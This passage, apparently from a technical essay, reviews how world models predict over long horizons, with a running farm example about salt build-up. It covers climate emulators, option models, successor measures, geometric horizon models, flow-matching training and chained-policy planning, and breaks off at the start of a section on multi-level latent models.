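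A short time step makes the separation harder to learn. If the upper 50 metres of the ocean receive an extra 4 watts per square metre, the water warms by about 0.6°C in a year but by only 0.0004°C in six hours, which is far less than ordinary changes in the weather. Watt-Meyer and colleagues suggest that slow heat uptake may be difficult to learn from six-hourly changes for this kind of reason.

Results from other emulators are mixed. *CAMulator* (2025) adjusted plausibly to an ocean 2°C warmer than any in its training, but its response to 4°C of warming appeared too weak. *LUCIE-3D* (2025) produced different climates under rising and constant carbon dioxide, which its developers take as confirmation that it learned the physical relationship and not an accidental correlation. That difference alone is weak evidence, because ACE2 also produced different climates in the two cases, and in ACE2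 the difference was an error.

A one-step model can simulate steady climates well and still get parts of a changing climate wrong, as ACE2-SOM did. Clark and colleagues trained it on simulated climates that had already settled at one, two and four times a recent carbon dioxide level. It then reproduced a settled climate at three times that level, which was not in its training data, with errors 54% to 96% smaller than those of a coarser physics-based model. When carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years, it tracked surface temperature and rainfall well, but its simulated stratosphere changed in sudden jumps.

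Clark and colleagues then quadrupled carbon dioxide all at once. In the physics-based model, the lower atmosphere warmed gradually because the ocean slowed the warming. In ACE2-SOM, it reached its final state in about 90 days, gaining heat that had no source. They infer that ACE2-SOM was mostly predicting the typical climate for a given carbon dioxide level rather than how the air changes over six hours. This gives good one-step predictions when the climate is settled.

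The 2026 emulator, called ACE2S-SHiELD+, largely fixes this. Clark and colleagues added simulations in which the two causes no longer moved together: the ocean warmed by 1°C a year, while carbon dioxide jumped every 30 days to a random level between a quarter and sixteen times the recent level. With the ocean 4°C warmer, the new emulator's pattern of warming was off by only 0.22°C, and after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide it followed the physics-based model through ten years of adjustment. It used about 25% less training data than either predecessor.

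Clark and colleagues also trained versions without the random carbon dioxide data. These versions kept the longer training runs and the random sampling, and some had a correction that balanced the global energy budget at every step. These repairs slowed the false response, but not to the right speed. The team trained each version from two random starting points and drew only conclusions that held for both, so an ensemble of such models might well have agreed on the wrong answer. For this kind of error, the choice of training data mattered much more than the repairs to the rollout.

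ACE2S-SHiELD+, the more responsive emulator, was also less stable. ACE2-SOM ran for 1,000 years in each of four climates without trouble, but ACE2S-SHiELD+ did so in only three. In year 506 of its fourth run, the water in its stratosphere fell almost to zero within a year, and the air near the surface then warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years, with no outside cause. The reason is still unknown, though further tests suggested that it was not mainly the new data or the energy correction. An agent planning with such a model could mistake a fault like this for a consequence of its own actions.

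The climate results give limited support to the case for better simulators. They show that a model that moves in six-hour steps can respond correctly to an influence that changes slowly over years. But Clark and colleagues needed an existing physics-based simulator to generate data in which carbon dioxide and ocean temperature varied separately, because nobody can run that experiment on the real atmosphere. A farmer could do something similar by randomly varying the watering on several plots, but the record would have to run long enough for the salt to matter.

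## The case for predicting the result of a whole course of action

A farmer who knows that a month of heavy watering adds 3 units of salt does not need to picture each of the thirty days. A model can likewise learn to predict where a course of action ends and how much reward it brings on the way. Ten month-long predictions in a row reach day 300. A month of watering allows a billion schedules, but the model makes forecasts only for the few that the agent would seriously consider.

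### Options and semi-Markov decision processes

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave the idea its standard form. They call a course of action an option and define it by the states in which it may start, the policy it follows, and the probability of stopping in each state. In their example of opening a door, the option may start wherever there is a door, its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and it stops once the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step, so an agent can compare "water lightly today" directly with "water heavily for 30 days".

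An option's policy can respond to what happens, so an option need not be a fixed list of moves. "Keep the topsoil damp for a month" would use more water in a dry month than in a wet one. "Water heavily for 30 days" stops after a set time, regardless of conditions in the field. Sutton and colleagues allow for this by letting the stopping rule depend on everything that has happened since the option began. Making the number of days left part of the state has the same effect.

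An agent that chooses among options makes decisions at irregular intervals. Between decisions, the state alone is not enough to predict the next action, which also depends on the option being run. For example, a robot arm holding a cup just above a table may be picking it up or putting it down. But when an option starts, the state and the chosen option determine the probabilities of the end state, the reward and the time taken, which are all the planner needs. A decision problem of this kind, in which actions take varying amounts of time, is a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP). Sutton and colleagues show that any MDP with a fixed set of options forms an SMDP, so planning and learning methods for SMDPs also work for options.

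### The two parts of an option model

A planner needs to know two things about an option. If option o starts in state s and runs for k steps, the first part of its model is the expected discounted reward until it stops:

$$r_s^o=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{k-1}\right]$$

The other part is the discounted distribution of end states:

$$p_{ss'}^o=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,\Pr(o\text{ stops in }s'\text{ after }k\text{ steps})$$

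The best value that the agent can achieve with its options then satisfies a Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it:

$$V(s)=\max_o\left[r_s^o+\sum_{s'}p_{ss'}^o\,V(s')\right]$$

A state's value is the reward collected during the best option plus the value of the state where that option ends. The one-step version of this equation multiplies the next state's value by γ, but here p already includes the discount. Rewards that come after an option of k steps must be weighted by γᵏ, and k may differ between end states. With the discount inside p, the planner can compare a one-day option with a thirty-day one without keeping track of time. *Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* (Silver and Ciosek, 2012) offers a way to interpret p. If the whole process has a 1 − γ chance of ending for good at every step, p is the probability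 that the option reaches its end state before that happens.

If the field's crop grows one unit a day under light watering and γ = 0.99, a month brings 26.0 units of discounted growth, and p puts a weight of 0.74 (0.99³⁰) on a field with the same amount of salt. If heavy watering adds 5.2% to daily growth, a month of it brings 27.4 units, and p puts the same weight on a field with 3 more units of salt. Ten calls to the heavy-watering model give salt levels of 3, 6, 9 and so on up to 30 on day 300. The discounted growth adds up to about 100, the same total that 300 perfect daily predictions would give. The option model's last forecast is also of a field with 30 units of salt and a dead crop, a failure that a value function would not show.

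That last forecast is also the hardest to learn. The model can learn from any month of heavy watering that salt rises by 3 units, but it needs data from very salty fields to learn that a crop at 27 units will be dead a month later.

Folding time into p makes the forecast harder to interpret. A weight of 0.74 could mean that the option is certain to end in a state after 30 days, or that it has an 82% chance of ending there after 10. The two are equivalent for maximising reward, but a farmer would want to know which it was. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) describes a simpler model that stores the probability of each end state separately from the option's average duration, and discounts by the average. This is easier to learn but only approximate. If an option takes 10 or 50 days with equal probability, the correct discount at γ = 0.99 is 0.755, while the average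 duration of 30 days gives 0.740. Abel proves a bound on the resulting error in value for problems where the agent has to reach a goal.

### How options shorten planning

Choosing between two options once a month for ten months gives 1,024 possible plans, while choosing daily for 300 days gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Sutton and colleagues demonstrated the saving on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, in which a third of all moves went in the wrong direction. They provided eight options, each taking the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two hallways. The planner started from the value of the goal and updated every cell in rounds. With single moves, correct values spread outwards by one cell per round, whereas with the hallway options every cell had an accurate value after two rounds.

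The goal in that test was a hallway, which the options could reach on their own. When Sutton and colleagues moved the goal to the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not reach it, so the planner also needed single moves. The planner still closely approximated the optimal value of every state by the fourth round.

A plan made from options can be worse than the best plan made from single actions. On the field, for instance, an agent that chooses once a month can't alternate heavy and light days. But if the option models are correct, the plan will earn on average what the planner predicted. Sutton and colleagues point out that planning with detailed states merged into coarse ones generally doesn't guarantee this, even when the models are correct.

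### Learning from single transitions

The obvious way to learn an option model is to run the option to its end many times and average the results. This is slow, and a 300-day record contains only ten separate months. Sutton and colleagues also give a method that learns from every single step. Suppose that the agent is in state s, takes the action that option o would have taken, receives reward r and arrives in s′. Let β(s′) be the probability that the option stops there. The method moves its estimate of the reward part towards

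$$r+\gamma\,(1-\beta(s'))\,\hat r_{s'}^o$$

and its estimate of the weight on each possible end state x towards

$$\gamma\left[\beta(s')\,\mathbb{1}(s'=x)+(1-\beta(s'))\,\hat p_{s'x}^o\right]$$

where 𝟙(s′ = x) is 1 if s′ is the state x and 0 otherwise. If the option stops in s′, then s′ is the end state. If it carries on, the model's existing forecast from s′ stands in for the rest.

If the state includes a day counter, the forecast for 30 days of heavy watering trains on one real day plus the forecast for the remaining 29. One day of heavy watering therefore improves the forecasts for 30 days and every shorter period. It also improves the model of any other option that would have watered heavily that day, even one the agent has never run. In the four rooms, models trained this way became accurate significantly faster than models that waited for each option to finish.

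This largely answers the objection that long predictions waste data, but it brings back some of the problems of small steps. The method is a form of bootstrapping, so errors in the shorter forecasts can pass into the longer ones, as they can with fixed-horizon values. The agent makes only ten predictions to reach day 300, but each may already contain errors from a chain of thirty daily steps.

### Building long models out of short ones

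Option models can also be joined together. Write R for the column of expected rewards, with one entry per starting state, and P for the table of discounted end-state weights, with a row for each start and a column for each end. The model for following option 1 and then option 2 is

$$R_{12}=R_1+P_1R_2,\qquad P_{12}=P_1P_2$$

The product P₁P₂ sums over all the states in which the first option might end and the second begin. It also multiplies the discounts, so two months at 0.74 each give 0.55, which is 0.99⁶⁰. The result is another option model, which the agent can combine with others. Multiplying the monthly model by itself gives a model for 60 days, and two more doublings give 120 and 240. A fourth multiplication joins the 240-day and 60-day models to give 300 days.

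Silver and Ciosek built a planning algorithm on this operation. They give it a list of subgoals, and for each one it keeps a model of the best option found so far. In every round, the algorithm tries to improve each option by chaining together any of its current models, so a model that spans many steps, once found for one subgoal, can be used for all the others.

One test of the compositional algorithm used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 12 discs, the shortest solution takes 4,095 moves. Planning with single moves took 4,096 rounds, and a method that first built its options and then planned with them took 1,142. The compositional algorithm took 13 rounds, plus one more for each further disc.

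Counting rounds overstates the gain, because each update in the compositional algorithm recomputes a whole row of end states and so takes more computation. The average number of updates per state fell less steeply, from 4,096 to 272. The gain also shrank when moves were unreliable. With eight discs and a 40% chance that a move went astray, the number of rounds fell from 763 to 54, but updates per state fell only from 10,059 to 6,858. Because each update took more computation, the algorithm may not have reduced total computation in that case.

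Silver and Ciosek gave the planner the true rules of the puzzle, so their result is about speed, not accuracy. If an agent joins thirty copies of a learned one-day model, it gets the same distribution over outcomes as from thirty-day rollouts of that model, including the accumulated error. Composition reduces the computation needed for long forecasts, but to make them more accurate, the agent needs a monthly model that has learned from what fields look like after a month.

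### A forecast for one policy only

A model of "water heavily for 30 days" can't predict what would happen if a farmer watered heavily only on dry days. It also goes out of date if the agent changes the option's policy. Any generative model of future states trained on a single policy has the same limitation.

Sutton and colleagues offer a partial solution for agents that need to change course partway through an option. The agent plans as if it would finish every option, but at each step it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again has the higher value. They prove that switching this way never lowers the expected reward. In one test, an agent had to cross an open space using options that each led to one of seven landmarks. It took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark it chose, and 474 when it could switch early and cut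 the corners. The best possible route took 425.

However, the guarantee covers reward, not the forecast of the end state. Suppose an agent plans a month of light watering, for which its model correctly predicts no new salt. Whenever the weather turns sunny, the agent finds that heavy watering is now worth more and switches to it. It earns at least as much reward as planned, but by the end of the month the soil could hold up to 3 more units of salt than predicted. To predict the end state accurately, an agent that interrupts its options would also have to forecast its interruptions.

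### Choosing the options

Sutton and colleagues assumed that someone would supply the subgoals. Nearly two decades later, in *When Waiting is not an Option*, Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) still described what makes a good set of options as an open question. Part of the difficulty is that an agent with unlimited time to think would not need options, since single actions are enough for the best policy. Harb and colleagues therefore judge options by how much thinking they save. They give the agent a penalty η each time it switches options. If an option has a constant probability κ of continuing, the average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. At γ = 0.99, this is about 0.11η for an option that continues with probability 0.9, compared with η for single actions. The agent learns when to stop each option by weighing this penalty against reward, and Harb and colleagues report better performance on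 Atari games.

Finding the best set of options is hard even when the agent knows the problem exactly. Abel reports that Jinnai and co-workers proved it NP-hard to pick the smallest set that lets a standard planning algorithm finish within a given number of rounds, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. The approximate methods he describes take more computing than solving the original problem. But an agent may not need the best set. In Abel's small grid worlds, the optimal options started close to bottlenecks such as doorways, and simpler methods can find those bottlenecks.

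Each option gives the planner another choice to consider, so more options are not always better. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, trace part of this problem to subgoals that specify every aspect of the state. An option to reach one exact state is useful only near that state, so the agent needs an enormous number of such options. Their algorithm picks out a few relevant features for each subgoal, and the resulting options apply much more widely. In the field, one such option would be to make the topsoil damp, whatever the weather and the size of the plants. The subgoal would not include salt, but the option's model would still need to predict it.

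None of these criteria measures whether an option makes slow effects easier to forecast. A set of options could greatly reduce the agent's computation and still leave it unable to predict how much salt a season will add.

### Learning the options and the model together

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentOWL, a system that learns its options and a coarse model of their effects at the same time. The researchers give it a list of goals, such as touching a particular object in a game. Each option has one goal and runs until it achieves the goal or times out. The model takes in the full current state and predicts only which goals will be satisfied when the option ends. It consists of many short programs written by a language model, and AgentOWL learns from experience how much weight to give each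 one.

The options and the model help each other in three ways. AgentOWL trains a policy inside the coarse model and uses it to choose what to try in the real environment, then gradually stops relying on that policy in case the model is wrong. When no existing option can reach a new goal, a language model suggests an intermediate goal that might help reach it. Because options can call other options, practising a hard goal also trains the simpler skills it needs.

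That last feature causes instability, because when a low-level option improves, the effects of every option that calls it change too. AgentOWL therefore ignores training episodes that involved a sub-option which was neither well practised nor reliable. Without this safeguard, it learned less or needed more data in most of the environments.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested AgentOWL on three hard Atari games and a simulated robot that stacks blocks. They counted an option as mastered once it succeeded in more than half of its last 100 attempts. AgentOWL mastered more options than the alternatives, although some of them were ahead early on. In one stacking test, it trained on 15 of 16 starting layouts and then succeeded in all 100 attempts on the sixteenth, while a standard method without a model succeeded in 73%. These results are promising, but the settings are small, and the system needs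 a list of fewer than 100 goals, roughly in order of difficulty. It also receives a list of objects and positions instead of the pixels most agents would receive.

AgentOWL would probably do badly on the field because of the shortcuts it uses to learn from less data. It starts out biased towards assuming that an option changes its own goal and leaves the others alone. This is sensible for a robot lifting a block, but the salt is a side effect of watering. A second problem arises when AgentOWL chains two options. Its model predicts only which goals hold after the first option, so AgentOWL samples a full state in which those goals hold, regardless of the state in which the first option started. If no goal mentions salt, a field that began the month with 20 units might begin the next with 2. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that this step is approximate, but for a slowly changing variable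 such as salt, it could erase the value that the forecast needs to carry forward.

### Harm between the start and the end

An accurate option model can also miss harm that comes and goes while the option runs. Suppose the field floods in the second week of heavy watering, and salty water runs into a neighbour's well. By day 30 the field has drained. If the agent's reward includes a penalty for flooding, the reward part of the model will count it, but only as part of a total. Otherwise, neither part of the model reflects the flood. A daily rollout would have predicted a flooded field on day 12, if it was still accurate by then, and a person might have noticed.

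The equations allow two repairs. The first is to replace the reward with another signal. If that signal is 1 on each day the field is flooded and 0 otherwise, the same learning rule will give the expected discounted number of flooded days. The second is to change the stopping rule so that the option ends as soon as the field floods. The flood then appears among the end states, with a weight that reflects its probability, and the agent can choose again at that point. Sutton and colleagues suggest that an option should stop when something unexpected takes it outside the conditions it was designed for.

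Both repairs require someone to have thought of flooding in advance, and the second can produce so many early stops that the agent is back to taking short steps. Salt is still in the soil on day 30, so a model that predicts the full end state will include it without either repair, even if nobody has listed it as a harm.

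## Predicting where a policy leads without simulating the path

An option model predicts where a course of action ends, so if the course lasts a month, the model can miss a flood that drains away before the month is over. A successor measure also includes the states along the way. It is the discounted distribution of the future states that a policy will visit, and an agent can learn it without predicting those states in order.

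### The state at a random stopping time

Suppose that an agent in state s takes action a and follows policy π from then on. Let X be any set of states, such as those in which the field is under water. The successor measure gives X the weight

$$M^\pi(X\mid s,a)=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{n-1}\,\Pr(S_n\in X)$$

where Sₙ is the state after n steps. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights of all the states add up to 1, so the successor measure is an ordinary probability distribution.

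In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (2026), Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues explain the successor measure by imagining a process that halts at each step with probability 1 − γ, much as Silver and Ciosek explained the discount in option models. The process continues through n − 1 steps and halts on the nth with probability (1 − γ)γⁿ⁻¹, which is the weight on the nth step in the sum. The successor measure is therefore the distribution of the state in which the process halts. At γ = 0.99, the average halting time is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps. Half of the halts occur within 69 steps, and about 5% occur at step 300 or later.

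A sample from the successor measure is the field on a randomly chosen day. If the farmer waters heavily every day, the average sample has 10 units of salt, and about 5% show a dead crop. If the field is flooded from day 12 to day 14, about 2.7% of samples show the flood.

The successor measure satisfies a Bellman equation. The first term of the sum is 1 − γ times the probability that the next state is in X. Every later term contains at least one factor of γ. Taking out that factor leaves the original sum again, except that it now starts from the next state S′ and the action A′ that the policy takes there. So

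$$M^\pi(X\mid s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{1}(S'\in X)+\gamma\,M^\pi(X\mid S',A')\right]$$

where 𝟙(S′ ∈ X) is 1 if S′ is in X and 0 otherwise. At γ = 0.99, the process halts tomorrow with probability 0.01, and the answer is tomorrow's state. With probability 0.99 it carries on, and the answer comes from the forecast that starts tomorrow. The learning rule for option models has the same form. Here the probability of stopping is 1 − γ in every state, and there is no further discount.

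### Forecasts of any chosen signal

A general value function forecasts the discounted total of any signal, whether or not that signal is part of the agent's reward. It needs a policy, a discount factor and a signal c that depends on the state. For signals of this kind, the successor measure contains the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{n-1}c(S_n)\right]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[c(S^+)\right]}{1-\gamma}$$

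The left side is the general value function, and the right side is the average signal c in the halting state S⁺ multiplied by the average lifetime of the process. If c is the reward, the general value function is the ordinary value function. If c marks flooded days, as in the repair for option models, the total is about 2.7 for the flood on days 12 to 14.

A general value function is a single number for each state and action, so it is much easier to learn than a distribution over states. But someone has to choose the signal before training, and a poor choice can hide a danger. With the salt level as the signal, the forecast for heavy watering amounts to an average of 10 units, which looks safe. A signal that is 1 whenever salt is at or above 30 units would reveal the danger.

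A model of the successor measure lets the agent choose the signal later. It can also distinguish the healthy field from the doomed one, even though both had a value of about 100. About 5% of the samples for the doomed field show a dead crop, compared with none for the healthy field.

### Generative models of future states

When there are few states, an agent can store these forecasts in a table, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993 as the "successor representation". A table won't work for camera images or a robot's joint angles, so *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (Janner, Mordatch and Levine, 2020) introduced the γ-model, a neural network trained to produce samples of the future state. Later papers call it a geometric horizon model because the halting time follows a geometric distribution. It is a jumpy model, since it produces a distant state without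 the states in between.

Training uses single recorded transitions. Suppose the agent took action a in state s and arrived in s′. With probability 1 − γ, the training target is s′. Otherwise, the policy chooses an action in s′, the current model samples a future state from there, and that sample becomes the target. The recorded action a can come from any source, so an agent can learn about many policies from one set of records. The forecasts are less reliable for a policy that often chooses actions missing from the records.

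Janner and colleagues also show how to reach a long horizon with several shorter jumps. Let γ be the discount factor of the model and γ̃ the larger one that the agent wants. The agent feeds each sampled state back into the model and gives the nth sample the weight

$$\alpha_n=\frac{(1-\tilde\gamma)(\tilde\gamma-\gamma)^{n-1}}{(1-\gamma)^n}$$

For γ̃ = 0.99, a one-step model needs 299 predictions to cover 95% of the total weight. A model with γ = 0.9, whose jumps average 10 steps, needs 29. A model with γ = 0.98, whose jumps average 50 steps, needs only five, because the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

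Making fewer predictions during planning gives errors fewer chances to build up. But Janner and colleagues acknowledge that a larger γ moves the problem into training, where the model learns from its own predictions, including their errors. At γ = 0.99, 99% of the training targets come from the model and 1% from real observations.

*Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) uses these models to evaluate plans that switch from one policy to another with a fixed probability at each step, without extra training for each combination of policies. But its experiments were small, with four policies, sequences of two policies, and average horizons of 5 and 10 steps.

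### How Temporal Difference Flows trains a long-horizon model

*Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods struggled to predict accurately beyond 20 to 50 steps. The paper's own method uses flow matching, which trains a network to turn random noise into realistic samples.

A flow-matching model starts with a random point X₀ and moves it gradually from time t = 0 to t = 1. This time belongs to the sampling procedure and has nothing to do with days in the field. At each moment, the network gives the velocity at which the point should move. To train it on a real example X₁, the researchers pick a random t and a point on the straight line from X₀ to X₁:

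$$X_t=(1-t)X_0+tX_1$$

The correct velocity along this line is X₁ − X₀, and the loss is the squared difference between that and the network's output. Lines from many examples can pass close to the same point, so the network learns their average velocity at that point. Moving random points according to these average velocities transforms their distribution into that of the examples.

In a geometric horizon model, X₁ is usually a sample from the model itself. The simplest method generates that sample, draws fresh noise and trains on a new line between the two. Because this noise is independent of the sample, the lines often cross and the velocity targets are noisy.

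The best method in the 2025 paper avoids these new lines by copying velocities from an older, frozen version of the model. Its loss is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left\|v_t(X_t\mid s,a)-(s'-X_0)\right\|^2+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left\|v_t(\hat X_t\mid s,a)-\bar v_t(\hat X_t\mid s',a')\right\|^2$$

where v is the velocity that the network is learning and v̄ is the frozen version's. The first term is ordinary flow matching towards the real next state s′. For the second term, the frozen model starts from noise and moves towards a future state of s′, but stops partway, at time t. The new model then learns to have the same velocity at that point. The terms have weights of 1 − γ and γ because the Bellman equation mixes the next state and the later forecast in those proportions.

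Farebrother and colleagues prove that the simple method and the one that copies velocities both converge to the true successor measure if every round of training minimises the loss exactly. Convergence can be slow for long horizons. At γ = 0.99, each round is guaranteed to reduce the remaining error by only 1%. They also prove that, when both methods start a round with the same suitable model, copying velocities gives less noisy training updates. The extra noise in the simple method has a factor of γ², so it matters most at long horizons.

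The 2026 paper credits the design with controlling the bias from bootstrapping. The design probably helps because each round adds less error for the next round to copy. But the theorems are about noise and ideal training, and they don't rule out a steady bias in a real network. The frozen model can still be wrong about s′, and the new model will copy the mistake.

In the experiments, models trained on 10 million transitions from an exploration policy had to predict the behaviour of other policies on simulated robots and in a maze. At γ = 0.99, copying velocities reduced the squared error of the value estimates about tenfold compared with the simple method, averaged over four types of environment. The error in the distribution of future states fell by about a third. For a walking robot, copying velocities gave a squared value error of 28, compared with 225 for the simple method and more than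 2,400 for two older types of generative model.

Another method reuses the noise that produced each sample, so the lines cross less. With straight lines, it worked about as well as copying velocities. When Farebrother and colleagues switched to curved paths, it performed much worse, as they had predicted from their analysis, while the velocity-copying method still worked well.

### Chaining policies

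In their 2026 paper, Farebrother and colleagues extend Thakoor's approach to long sequences of policies, each of which can have its own switching probability. A single network takes a code for the policy and a discount factor as inputs, so it can make forecasts for many policies at many horizons.

Let αₖ be the probability of switching away from the kth policy at each step. The process stays in phase k for another step only if it neither halts nor switches, which has probability βₖ = γ(1 − αₖ). This is the phase's own discount factor. When phase k ends, the cause is a halt with probability hₖ = (1 − γ)/(1 − βₖ), and a switch otherwise. To halt in phase k, the process must first switch out of every earlier phase, so the weight of phase k in the forecast for the whole plan is

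$$w_k=h_k\,(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_{k-1})$$

For the first phase, this is simply h₁.

For example, a plan might use heavy watering followed by light watering, with γ = 0.99 and β₁ = 0.98. Each day, the heavy phase has a 1% chance of halting and a 1% chance of switching, for a 2% chance of ending, so w₁ = h₁ = 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. The last phase never switches, so β₂ = γ and h₂ = 1, and its weight is w₂ = 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

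To evaluate the plan, the agent first samples a state S₁ from the heavy-watering model at 0.98. This state is 50 days ahead on average, with about 5 units of salt. Starting from S₁, the agent samples S₂ from the light-watering model at 0.99, which adds another 100 days on average and no salt. The estimated value of the plan is

$$100\left[0.5\,r(S_1)+0.5\,r(S_2)\right]$$

If the models are exact, the average of many such estimates is the plan's true value. Each estimate takes two predictions, however many days the plan covers.

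### Results with robots and mazes

Farebrother and colleagues tested the method on 35 tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze or a robot arm moves cubes. They used recorded behaviour to train five kinds of policy, each of which tries to reach whatever goal state it is given. The planner used the jumpy model to propose sequences of intermediate goals, usually 256 sequences for a maze and 1,024 for cubes, and scored each sequence by the method above. It took the first action of the best sequence and then planned again.

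The table compares planning over the strongest kind of base policy with two hierarchical methods, HIQL and SHARSA, which learn during training to choose intermediate goals or skills.

| Task | HIQL | SHARSA | With jumpy planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 96% | 91% | 94% |
| Largest maze | 65% | 56% | 79% |
| One cube | 15% | 70% | 97% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 9% | 67% |

The benefit was greatest on long tasks. Simple imitation policies never completed the four-cube tasks by themselves, but succeeded 76% of the time when the planner chained them. In the largest maze, though, planning raised the same kind of policy's success rate from 0% to only 3%.

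On long tasks, chaining policies had about three times the success rate of planning with single actions (a 201% relative improvement). The action planner used a one-step model with the same architecture and training procedure. Chaining also gave an 89% improvement over choosing one policy and keeping it, so the sequence itself helped. Relative gains can be large when the alternative rarely succeeds. The comparison with single actions also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better predictions, because chaining gives the planner far fewer decisions to make, which could help even if both models were equally accurate.

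The planner also replans from the real state at every step, which corrects earlier errors. Most results changed little when it replanned only every five steps, but with one kind of policy, success on the four-cube tasks fell from 39% to zero.

### Making long and short forecasts agree

Farebrother and colleagues added a consistency loss to make the model's forecasts at different horizons agree. A long forecast can start with one real step, followed by a shorter forecast and then a long forecast from wherever the shorter one lands. For a long discount factor γ and a shorter one β, the three parts have these weights:

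$$1-\gamma,\qquad \gamma\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\beta},\qquad \gamma\,\frac{\gamma-\beta}{1-\beta}$$

At γ = 0.995 and β = 0.98, about 0.5% of the training targets come from observed next states, 25% from the model's shorter forecasts and 75% from its long forecasts. Ordinary training at this horizon would take 99.5% of its targets from long forecasts, which are harder to learn than shorter ones. But the method also has to start some long forecasts from states the model generated. To limit the damage from bad samples, the researchers applied the consistency loss to no more than a quarter of each training batch.

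With one kind of policy in the largest maze, the loss reduced the error in the predicted distribution by 28%, from 7.29 to 5.25. The largest reduction in the full results was about a third, on a two-cube task. At long horizons, fewer predicted states were on the far side of a wall the robot could not have passed through.

Planning success improved by only about 5% in relative terms. Farebrother and colleagues attribute the small gain to the plans' horizons of roughly 50 to 100 steps, at which the model was already accurate enough to rank plans correctly. Their detailed settings range from 20 to 200 steps per phase, however, and the plans that achieved 67% on four cubes had seven phases of 25 steps each. These results therefore provide little evidence of how well the planner would do with a single jump of several hundred steps.

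*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2026) uses real observations for the shorter part of the forecast, starting the long forecast from a state later in the same recording. The model still needs bootstrapping to join pieces of different recordings. When the resulting samples were used as extra goals in training an imitation policy, average success on navigation tasks that required such joining rose from 31% to 79%.

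A model that can join separate records could help when no single record is long enough. Suppose one farmer has records of a field's first 150 days under heavy watering, and another has records of a field that began with 15 units of salt and ended with 30. The model could join the two and predict the crop's failure, even though neither record runs for 300 days. This works only if the state includes salt. If the state is only a camera image, the model might join day 150 to the first day of a fresh field and predict that the crop would keep growing.

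### Missing dates and lost order

Samples from a geometric horizon model are future states with no indication of when they will occur. Janner and colleagues argue that an agent doesn't need this timing to make decisions. This is correct if the agent's only goal is to maximise expected total reward at the model's discount factor, because the successor measure determines that total exactly. But a farmer who needs to know when the crop will fail can't learn that from the samples. Farebrother and colleagues note that the successor measure preserves expected totals but not statistics of whole trajectories.

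Suppose one field's crop is certain to die on day 300, while another's has a 5% chance of dying tomorrow and will otherwise survive indefinitely. At γ = 0.99, a dead crop has a weight of about 5% in both forecasts, even though only the second field needs attention today.

A model that covers several horizons can help to tell them apart:

| Discount factor | Average halting time | Weight on a dead crop: certain death on day 300 | Weight on a dead crop: 5% chance of death tomorrow |
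|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 days | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 5% | 5% |
| 0.996 | 250 days | 30% | 5% |

The 2026 model was trained on discount factors up to 0.996, so it could in principle make all three forecasts. But recovering a date this way depends on small differences between forecasts, and the long forecasts are the least accurate. The short ones can miss the event. At a discount factor of 0.98, if a planner draws 256 samples of the first field, more often than not none of them will show a dead crop.

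Sometimes the state alone identifies the day a sample came from. Under constant heavy watering, for example, a sample with 20 units of salt must come from day 200. Adding a day counter to the state works more generally. Because salt never falls in this example, the chance that it has passed 30 units by a given day is the same as the chance that it is above 30 on that day. For a quantity that rises and falls, such as the water level, the distribution on each day isn't enough to determine when it first passed a limit.

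The order of events can matter as much as their dates. Samples might show the field flooded on some days and freshly fertilised on others. A flood after fertilising could wash the fertiliser into the neighbour's well, but separate samples don't show which came first. A chained plan preserves the order of its phases, since the agent samples each state from the one before, but it doesn't preserve the order of events within a phase.

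Random switching also changes the plan the agent is evaluating. If the farmer waters heavily for exactly 200 days, then switches to light watering, the salt stops at 20 units and the crop survives. A phase with a 0.5% chance of ending each day also lasts 200 days on average, but it lasts at least 300 days about 22% of the time. The forecast would include many dead crops that the farmer's fixed schedule would never produce.

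## The case for latent world models that run at several timescales

A geometric horizon model predicts the state of the field in 100 days, including the weather and the dampness of the topsoil, in as much detail as it predicts tomorrow's. Most of the detail at 100 days is guesswork. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and the company Advanced Machine Intelligence, favours a world model with several levels, in which only the lowest predicts fine detail. Each higher level predicts further ahead in more abstract terms, leaving out details it can no longer predict. For the field, the lowest level might predict tomorrow's soil moisture, and the highest might predict next season's salt level.

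LeCun and his co-workers have since built such a model. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single-level model has two weaknesses. First, a long prediction takes many small steps, so errors compound and the number of possible plans grows. Second, the latent state must carry the fast-changing detail needed to predict the next step, but that detail gets in the way when the agent compares a predicted state with its goal. For example, when a four-legged robot has to reach the corner of a maze, the position of its legs on arrival doesn't matter.

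*Orbis 2* (Mittal, Mousakhan et al., 2026) makes a similar argument about driving. It argues that coarse, slowly changing properties of a scene mostly determine what happens over long periods, so a latent state designed to preserve every texture is poorly suited to predicting it.

### Joint-embedding prediction

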